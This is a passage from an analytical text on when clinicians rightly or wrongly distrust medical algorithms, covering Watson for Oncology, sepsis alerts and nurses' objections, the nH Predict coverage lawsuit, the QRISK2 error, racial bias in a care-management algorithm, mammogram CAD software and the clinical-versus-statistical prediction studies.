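For cancer treatment, there is usually no correct answer against which to compare the machine's advice and the experts'. Diagnoses are easier to check, because a later test can often settle what the patient had. Di Nucci and colleagues suggest that the best available sign of a superior machine might be that experts, after considering its evidence, often admit that its advice was better than their own.

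Mao and colleagues found a significant difference in survival between patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice and those whose treatment did not. This kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of being older or sicker, because agreement with Watson tends to be lower for older patients and those with advanced disease, who are likely to die sooner on any treatment.

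The Bangkok study came closer to a fair test. A panel of experienced oncologists compared Watson's green option with the treatment the hospital's doctors had chosen, without knowing which was which. The two treatments were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. The researchers counted these pairs as acceptable without review, and the table includes them.

| | Watson's option acceptable | Watson's option unacceptable | Total |
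|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice acceptable | 219 | 47 | 266 |
| Doctors' choice unacceptable | 19 | 28 | 47 |
| Total | 238 | 75 | 313 |

Watson's option was unacceptable in 24% of pairs and the doctors' in 15%. In the 66 pairs where only one of the two was acceptable, the doctors' choice was the acceptable one 47 times (71%), so an oncologist there who ignored Watson whenever it disagreed with her would usually have been right.

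In the other 19 pairs, though, Watson's advice was the better of the two, and a concordance study would have counted all 19 against Watson. One involved a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer who had received only palliative radiation. Watson had recommended chemotherapy, and the panel agreed.

The panel's standard also favoured the hospital's own doctors, because the panel's members worked there and defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's practice. They reviewed the cases in 2019, one to two years after treatment, when some of Watson's and the doctors' options were out of date. IBM paid for the study, but the results were less favourable to Watson than most of the concordance figures.

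Another approach is to compare Watson's advice with written guidelines instead of doctors' decisions. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* describes a Dutch plan to score each of Watson's options for colon cancer from −2 to +2 by how well it fits the national guidelines. This would keep one hospital's habits from affecting the comparison, but any improvement on the guidelines would still count as an error.

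### Why oncologists could catch the errors

Oncologists could find Watson's worst mistakes without a concordance study because Watson recommended specific treatments, which they could check against the patient's chart, the published guidelines and the drug's label. A doctor who saw Watson recommend bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding, for example, could recognise the error immediately.

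The articles that Watson displayed also helped doctors check its advice. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors normally use taxanes only when it has. The study that Watson cited had tested the drug in patients whose cancer had spread. Kang could see that the evidence did not fit the patient, even though Watson could not show how it had reached the recommendation.

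A mistake like this is much stronger evidence against a system than a false sepsis alert is. Suppose a sound advice system recommended a plainly unsuitable drug once in 1,000 cases and a faulty one did so once in 50. A single such recommendation would then favor the conclusion that the system was faulty, with a likelihood ratio of 20. In the earlier example of a useful and a worthless sepsis model, twenty false alerts in a row had a combined ratio of only about 16. An oncologist could therefore have been justified in distrusting Watson after very few cases.

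Watson also gave an answer for every patient a doctor entered, so its errors were visible, unlike the cases a sepsis model missed, which set off no alert. The oncologists usually had a treatment in mind already, so they were likely to notice when Watson recommended a different one.

Some of the doubts were less justified. A doctor who rejected Watson's advice only because it disagreed with local practice had no way of knowing which was better. The 19 pairs in Bangkok show that this reaction would sometimes have denied a patient the better treatment. Advice was also hard to check for patients without good evidence to guide their treatment, such as those in the bladder cancer session. An oncologist could see that Watson's recommendation for these patients differed from her own, but not that it was wrong.

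Checking Watson's advice also required an oncologist. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had none, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time, according to the manager of the Bangkok hospital's Watson programme. He considered this a success, and it may have been, because generalists with little cancer training would otherwise have chosen the treatments alone. Somashekhar and colleagues also suggested that Watson might help most where expertise was scarce. But doctors in such hospitals were the least able to recognise an unsafe recommendation. The near-total agreement at UB Songdo was not evidence that the advice was good, because the doctors had no independent opinion to compare it with.

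### The end of the product

IBM had expected a great deal from Watson in medicine. In 2017 its health division employed 7,000 people, and the company valued the market at $200 billion. That same year, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston abandoned a separate Watson project after spending more than $60 million on it. In 2018 IBM scaled back part of its hospital business, citing weak demand, and laid off an undisclosed number of Watson Health workers.

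IBM later discontinued Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

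## Clinicians who doubted a model but had to follow it

An oncologist who disagreed with Watson could ignore it, because choosing the treatment was her job. Many clinicians do not have that freedom. A hospital can require a nurse to act on an alert she thinks is false, and an insurer can stop paying for care that a patient's doctor still recommends. In these cases, noticing an error does not protect the patient unless the clinician can act on it or persuade someone who can.

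Rules that require clinicians to follow a model also make their distrust harder to observe. If nurses follow 95 of every 100 alerts, the reason may be trust in the model or fear of discipline.

### Two nurses and a sepsis alert

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, and the protocol required Hart to give her a large dose of intravenous fluids immediately, according to an Associated Press report carried by Euronews, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025).

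Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to follow the protocol anyway, and he refused, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A doctor overheard the argument and settled it in his favour.

The published evidence for this is Hart's own account. The hospital would not discuss the case, saying only that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Euronews says the doctor ordered a slow infusion of fluids, but Scientific American says it was dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

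Neither report says whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct and the protocol was at fault. Even a perfectly accurate model could have led to the same order, because it would not have predicted whether she could tolerate the usual treatment. An exception for dialysis patients would have prevented that order.

In the other case, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, doubted the alert itself. She told the Wall Street Journal in June 2023 about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises her account, she was sure that the patient did not have sepsis and that the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. This is plausible, because leukaemia changes the white blood cell count, one of the signs doctors use to screen for sepsis.

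Beebe said that hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician agreed otherwise, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood despite the added cost to him and the risk of infection, and the test was negative.

The negative test supports Beebe's view of this patient, but one false alert is very weak evidence against a model. UC Davis disputes her description of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". But it also said that a nurse who disagreed should contact the physician, which is close to what Beebe described. A nurse who believes she needs permission will act as if she does, whatever the written policy says.

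Requiring a blood test after every alert may be reasonable, even when nurses doubt the alert. Suppose that nurses who feel sure an alert is false are right 95% of the time. Testing anyway would mean 19 unnecessary blood draws for each case of sepsis found. A hospital might accept that, especially for leukaemia patients, who are vulnerable to infection. A rule that made nurses give dialysis patients large doses of fluid would be much harder to justify, because each dose could cause serious harm. How much freedom nurses need therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and what the protocol tells them to do.

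### What nurses know that the software does not

Hart could see a catheter that the protocol did not account for. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information a clinician has. They mostly analyse the medical record, which may not show how a patient walks or answers questions.

Researchers at Columbia University built a model called Concern, which scores patients by how often nurses check on them and what kind of checks they make. Patients were more likely to deteriorate when nurses had been checking on them more often and had written notes such as "seems off". Becker's Hospital Review reports that in early results the model flagged deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods.

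This suggests that a nurse's worry is useful evidence that a patient is in danger, but it does not show that a lack of worry is good evidence that an alert is false. Beebe needed to be able to recognise false alerts reliably. A hospital could test whether nurses can do this by recording their opinions of each alert before the diagnosis is known.

### How often nurses report the conflict

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Of these, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Within that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% (about 78 nurses, or 7% of all respondents) could not override it at all.

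The union surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Firth's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* reports that 60% disagreed that their employer would put patient safety first when introducing AI. This figure may not hold for nurses in general, because the union campaigns for limits on AI and nurses with a grievance may be more willing to answer its survey.

The consulting firm McKinsey, which is not a union, reportedly got a similar result. According to the journal American Nurse, 61% of the 7,200 nurses McKinsey surveyed could not trust AI's suggestions. That figure doesn't measure how many nurses had to follow suggestions they distrusted, and none of these surveys can show whether the nurses' judgement was better than the software's.

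Some clinicians complain more about having to respond to every alert than about the model itself. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. That would be a lower rate of false alerts than the sepsis models had. But hospital policy requires staff to assess every flagged patient, which takes nurses away from other patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions.

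### The right to object

National Nurses United has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals. It wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI and to be protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

The nurses' contract at UC Davis Health contains a narrower right. It allowed Beebe, who is also a union representative, to request a formal discussion with management before the hospital introduced the BioButton in 2023. The BioButton is a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Managers told nurses on the bone marrow transplant unit that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that those three signs change late in this kind of bleeding. The device did not measure the early signs, which include slurred speech and difficulty waking.

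Her distrust was warranted because she had a specific reason to think the device would not do what managers said. The hospital tried it anyway and gave it up after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors, but even that supports the nurses more firmly than anything in either sepsis case.

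The contract gave the nurses a chance to argue against the device before it arrived, but a nurse in Hart's position, with a patient in front of her, needs the right to ignore its alerts.

### Forecasts of how long a patient will need care

Doctors in nursing facilities can keep recommending care, but they cannot make an insurer pay for it. Most people eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans often cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive daily nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital, but the insurer can refuse to cover a stay or stop paying partway through.

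UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, manages this care through a subsidiary, naviHealth. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the software's estimates include the length of the stay, the patient's likely recovery, the amount of therapy, the help needed at home and the chance of returning to hospital.

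A forecast based on how long similar patients stayed doesn't measure how much care a patient needs. If nH Predict gives the median stay, half of those patients stayed longer, even if the forecast is perfectly accurate. Past stays also reflect past decisions about payment. If insurers cut some of them short, a model trained on those records would predict shorter stays.

In a lawsuit, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to deny coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that he had the fractures,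 that appeals were made for him and that his later care was not covered, but it denies that an algorithm made the decision.

Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents, obtained by STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software had forecast. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, so the target more plausibly applied to an average over many patients. Even then, staff would have had to offset each long stay with shorter ones.

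UnitedHealth replies that only doctors deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. It says about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the forecasts to plan patients' discharge. The coordinators can approve care but must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors.

Both accounts could be partly true. UnitedHealth says coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. Nobody can deny further care until somebody reviews the case, so a forecast can affect when coverage ends even if a doctor makes every decision. In one case from June 2019, before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans, the software forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied coverage on day 17. That timing would be expected whether staff obeyed the forecast or used it to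 schedule a genuine review.

A doctor can sign a decision without considering the case. A complaint in a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

### The Senate's figures

The clearest data come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The table shows the share of requests for advance approval that UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans initially denied.

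| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The increase is documented in the company's own data, but its cause is less certain. The subcommittee notes that 2022 was the first full year naviHealth handled requests for skilled nursing facilities. However, these figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about ending coverage for patients already in a facility.

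According to a company presentation from January 2022, coordinators completed nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the software decided on admissions. In its 2026 court filing, the company says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which suggests they used it before then.

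The company was also testing other automation. Minutes from April 2021 record that one model made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, denials increased because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. This may be true, since a tool that helps reviewers find evidence could increase denials by correcting mistakes, but somebody would have to re-examine the denied cases to check. The subcommittee called the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible, and did not claim to have shown that nH Predict caused the increase.

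Denials remain common. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites a federal inspector general's report that Humana, which has also used naviHealth, denied 13.5% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. The subcommittee had put Humana's rate at 6.3% for 2022.

### What a successful appeal proves

The patients' complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News reports and social media posts often turn the first figure into a "90% error rate" for nH Predict.

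Out of 10,000 denials, those rates would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials would get no second review, so anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100% of all denials could be wrong.

Potter gives 2023 figures for all kinds of care under Medicare Advantage. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Every 10,000 denials therefore led to about 1,200 appeals and 960 reversals. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 10% and 98% of the denials were wrong, depending on the denials that nobody appealed.

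The true share of denials that were wrong is probably well above 10%. If it were 10%, nearly all of the 1,000 or so wrongly denied patients would have to appeal, but only 240 of the 9,000 whose denials were correct. Patients probably can't tell the two apart that well, and some wrongly denied patients must be too ill to appeal or unaware that they can. Still, people probably appeal more often when their case is strong and a doctor is willing to support it, so we can't assume that 80% or 90% of all denials were wrong.

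A reversal does not always mean that the treating doctor was right from the start. The doctor may have sent records that the first reviewer lacked, or the patient's condition may have changed. The insurer might also concede because contesting the case would cost more than paying. An appeal decides whether the plan must cover the care, which is a different question from whether the care would help.

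The treating doctors' opinions are not neutral evidence, because nursing facilities earn money from longer stays, just as insurers save money from shorter ones. In a better test, independent doctors would review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, without knowing the forecast or the insurer's decision. The inspector general came closer to this by examining individual claims. According to the senators' letter, some large insurers had denied post-acute care that traditional Medicare would have covered. So treating doctors were right in at least some cases, but this does not show how often nH Predict was responsible.

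### The lawsuit in late 2026

The families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealthcare made that promise to patients, so the case does not test whether a treating doctor has any right to overrule an insurer's software.

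The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company paid and assessed the staff who used it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court did not decide whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions.

In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of other patients. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the families until 31 December to request this and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date. But on 1 September the court gave the families' experts more time and asked both sides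 to propose new dates for the remaining steps. A similar case against Humana is no further along. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) schedules written arguments on the same question until April 2027.

A verdict for the families would establish that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who made the decisions, but not that the doctors were right about how much care the patients needed. The court also ruled that UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, rules or underlying data, so the case may end without any independent test of the forecasts.

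## Faulty models that clinicians did not notice

Nurses such as Adam Hart and Melissa Beebe knew they disagreed with the software. But clinicians can also use a faulty tool for years without doubting it. Such cases belong in the "unnoticed fault" cell of the earlier table. The known cases may be unusual, because smaller or better-hidden faults may never be found.

### A heart-risk calculator that misread patients' records

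In 2016 many British family doctors used QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Some ran it inside SystmOne, the company TPP's records program, which could fill in the calculator from the patient's record. According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), TPP found an error in this calculator in April 2016 and corrected it in June. By then the error may have affected scores for seven years.

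The QRISK2 formula was sound, but the software gave it the wrong information. GPs record diagnoses as standard codes, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne, so TPP's program had to translate between them. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were missing from the calculator and that the translation added further mistakes. According to Geddes's *QRISK2 review process*, a letter the health service sent to GPs in June 2016, doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand avoided the error.

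Suppose a man has a condition that raises his risk from 8.8% to 11% (the figures are invented), but the program does not recognise the condition's code. His doctor sees 8.8%, a believable score for a middle-aged man, and does not offer him a statin because the score is below the 10% cut-off. Geddes writes that the average error was fairly small and that the main danger was to patients whose scores crossed a treatment threshold. Some scores were too high, so other patients may have taken statins they did not need.

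TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000. It seems to have made this rough estimate by multiplying 2,600 practices by about 100 patients each. Geddes said an average practice might need to review roughly 100 patients at most, so the total may leave out people whose scores changed too little to matter.

The MHRA (2016), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk to these patients to be low. That is plausible for the group as a whole, but a few patients could have been seriously harmed. Grant Ingrams, a GP who spoke for the profession on IT, told the doctors' magazine Pulse that harm was possible "both ways": a patient whose risk was underestimated might since have had a stroke, and one whose risk was overestimated might have had side effects from a statin.

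Recalculating the scores did not show exactly how wrong the old ones had been, because the new scores used patients' current records and a change could also come from ageing or a new illness. The hardest cases were people on statins whose new score was below 10%. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without it. Geddes suggested that these patients could continue with the drug or try stopping it. The patient review programme ran until October 2017, and TPP funded payments to practices of £6.50 per affected patient.

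### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms and found that it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

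The algorithm's outcome label was the total cost of a patient's medical care in the following year. Sicker people usually need more care, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, even for people with insurance; some Black patients trust the health system less; and some doctors may treat Black patients differently.

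Two hypothetical patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and has a planned operation, at a total cost of $12,000. The other struggles to get time off work, misses appointments and receives care that costs $10,200. An algorithm that predicts these costs correctly will give the second patient a lower score, although he is just as sick. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this problem, because the developers' algorithm still used each patient's past treatments and costs.

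Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's software automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit. The table compares Black and White patients with similar scores.

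| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, at the cut-off for the top 3% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Checking the algorithm against costs would have shown that it worked about equally well for both groups. In 2016, outside experts at the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. The fault appears only when the algorithm is checked against data on patients' health.

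The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how it would change who qualified. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real replacement would probably change less, because no model can predict perfectly who will be sickest. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% in a model trained to predict total costs, and 26.7% in one trained to predict how many chronic illnesses would flare up. Both estimates depend on the number of chronic illnesses being a good measure of need, although it ignores their severity. But Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so a different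 measure of health would probably not remove the gap.

The algorithm was in use from at least 2013 to 2019. The researchers' conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), reports that it reached 70 million people, although only those near a cut-off could have gained or lost a place because of the fault. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

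### Mammogram software that did not help radiologists find more cancers

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare began to pay more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

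The early evidence was encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and the software could have reduced those misses by 77%. In another study, by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists found 41 cancers without the software and only eight more with it, an increase of 19.5%.

In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists read each mammogram unaided and then looked at the software's marks. Under the FDA's rules, radiologists must not dismiss a suspicious area because the software has left it unmarked. The marks could therefore only increase the number of cancers detected. This design cannot show whether radiologists who expect help from the software become less careful in their first reading.

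Researchers at the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammography records to cancer registries, later tested the software in ordinary practice. Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study in 2007, as MDedge's *computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* reported. The study covered 43 clinics, seven of which began using the software between 1998 and 2002. In 2015 the consortium published a larger comparison of about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it.

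| | Seven clinics, before | Seven clinics, after | 2015 study, without | 2015 study, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In the seven clinics, the software led to about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The increase in sensitivity may have been due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer. The larger study found neither an increase in false alarms nor a benefit.

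The study's most worrying result was that 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software had a sensitivity of about 83% with it and 90% without it. They may have paid less attention to areas that the software did not mark. The researchers advised caution because the result came from a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used the software for more difficult mammograms.

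A British trial supports using the software in place of a second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that one reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.06 for two readers without it. The single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests, 3.9% instead of 3.4%. All the readers were experienced, so the result may not apply to others. A clinic that normally uses two readers might need only one with the software, but the American clinics mostly added it to the reading they already did. For them, it failed in the sense that it was no better than usual care, although it could detect many cancers on its own.

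### What one clinician could have seen

Oncologists could recognise some of Watson's bad recommendations immediately, but a risk of 8.8%, a slightly low priority score or an unmarked area on a mammogram looks normal. A clinician could have noticed these faults only as a pattern across many patients, and most clinicians had too few patients to see one. The table gives rough estimates of what one clinician might have been able to count.

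| Tool | What the clinician counts | Expected if nothing were wrong | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Heart attacks and strokes over ten years, among 20 patients with wrong scores | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Care-management algorithm | Average chronic illnesses, among 8 Black patients above the cut-off | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Mammogram software | Cancers missed in a year, out of 10 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The first row uses Pulse's early figure of around 20 patients for each GP partner, and assumes that all of these patients scored 9% when their real risk was 11%. The second assumes a doctor with 1,500 patients, 45 of whom are in the top 3%, and a racial gap that is the same above the cut-off as at the cut-off. The third assumes a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year, and that the small difference in sensitivity in the 2015 study is real.

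Each of these numbers would typically vary by about one in either direction by chance, so even a clinician who kept perfect records could not have distinguished the fault from bad luck. For the second row, this assumes that patients' illness counts typically differ from the average by two or three.

Clinicians also received little feedback on the models' errors. It might take ten years to find out that a QRISK2 score was wrong, and a statin could prevent the heart attack that would have shown who was at risk. If a patient missed a place in a care-management programme, no later event would show that he should have had the extra nurse. A woman whose radiologist missed a cancer might be diagnosed months later at another clinic.

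The mammogram software's successes, by contrast, were easy to see. A radiologist who overlooked a cancer until the software marked it would have good reason to remember the help, but she would have no such memory of a cancer she missed with the software and would have found without it. With the Epic Sepsis Model, the false alarms stood out instead, so staff had more reason to complain about it.

Combining data from many clinicians solves the problem of small numbers, but it reveals a model's fault only if somebody makes the right comparison. Average risk across all SystmOne patients might have looked normal, since some scores were too high and others too low. The care-management algorithm looked fair when judged by average costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found its fault because they had its inputs, its scores and data on patients' later health, and compared patients by race.

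The QRISK2 error was different because a single GP could have found it without waiting for patient outcomes. If she had typed an affected patient's details into the online calculator, she would have seen two different scores. But she would have needed a reason to check a believable score.

### Whether any clinician objected

Some GPs did have such a reason. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages in SystmOne had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the calculator in May 2016 (*Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). This is hard to reconcile with the official account that TPP identified the errors in April, unless the earlier messages concerned a narrower problem. The regulator had known about the fault since 26 April, according to Management in Practice, and later ordered TPP to switch the calculator off. It said it would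 investigate whether the tool should have stayed active for so long.

The health service credits TPP with identifying the errors but does not explain how. A GP's complaint could have prompted the company to check, although neither TPP nor the regulator mentioned one. William Beeby, another GP representative, described QRISK2 to Pulse as "the tool we've been told to use" and said doctors would lose confidence in it if it was inaccurate. His remark suggests they had trusted it until then, perhaps because national guidance endorsed it.

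Obermeyer and colleagues examined which patients were enrolled in the care-management programme, though they did not ask doctors for their opinions of its algorithm. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those whom a health-based model rated as sickest would have given 26.9%. The doctors closed only about a tenth of the gap between those two figures, and even that could be due to chance.

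This does not prove that the doctors trusted the scores. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, and a doctor may have lacked the time to argue for a patient with a low score. But if doctors recognised that the algorithm scored their Black patients too low, they rarely managed to correct for it.

A doctor could have had good reason to distrust this algorithm without analyzing any patient data. Researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. A doctor who knew this, and knew that the algorithm predicted costs, could have worked out that it would underestimate Black patients' needs. But she would have had to ask what the score measured, because its use in choosing patients for extra care suggested that it measured need.

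The mammogram software drew the clearest objections, so it is a weaker example of an unnoticed fault than the other two tools. Some specialists doubted it in print while most clinics went on using it. In 2004, three years before the first large study, Elmore and Carney asked in the title of an article whether the software's "promise" had "outstripped performance". In 2009 Philpotts asked in the journal *Radiology* whether it could be detrimental.

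Other specialists remained confident. Ferris Hall, who wrote an editorial on the 2007 study, called its results surprising and disappointing, which suggests he had expected better. A year later Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), several of whom worked in a hospital radiology department, argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that the software would become increasingly important to radiologists if its designers dealt with some problems. A later review, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, acknowledges conflicting studies but still describes a general consensus that the software improves detection to some degree.

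In one study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. This is not evidence of distrust, because even a radiologist who valued the software would reject nearly all of its marks. At best, it could be expected to reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Rejecting marks so often may also have reassured radiologists that they were still making their own decisions.

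Clinics kept using the software after the negative studies. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of American clinics with digital mammography used it in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016. Some may have kept it for the money, because Medicare paid about $7 extra for each examination and many private insurers paid more than $20.

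## Accurate models that clinicians also rejected

Clinicians have also rejected tools that work. This is the opposite of the mistake American clinics made when they kept using mammogram software that did not help them find more cancers. Psychologists have argued about the rejection of useful tools since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas.

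### Formulas against experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how each offender would do on parole by counting favourable and unfavourable facts from a list of 21, such as age and number of previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

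In a 1941 study, researchers used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The hospital's psychiatrists also predicted the responses at a case conference. The scale put about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct outcome group out of five, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that even the 45% is too high, because the predictions may have influenced the staff who later judged the outcomes.

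By the time Meehl published his book in 1954, about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with those of experts, and the statistical method did as well or better in every one. The book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians and prompted many more comparisons. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had counted 136. The statistical method was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in eight. To count as clearly better, a method had to lead by roughly the difference between 60% and 50% correct.

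In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, so a lack of information cannot explain why they did worse. Training and experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. The experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview.

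This research gives clinicians a reason to doubt their own judgement, but not to trust any particular product. The first Epic Sepsis Model was also a formula, but a poor one. The studies cover parole, college grades and bankruptcies as well as medicine. They are best read as evidence of what a well-made formula can do with the facts it is given.

### The broken-leg case

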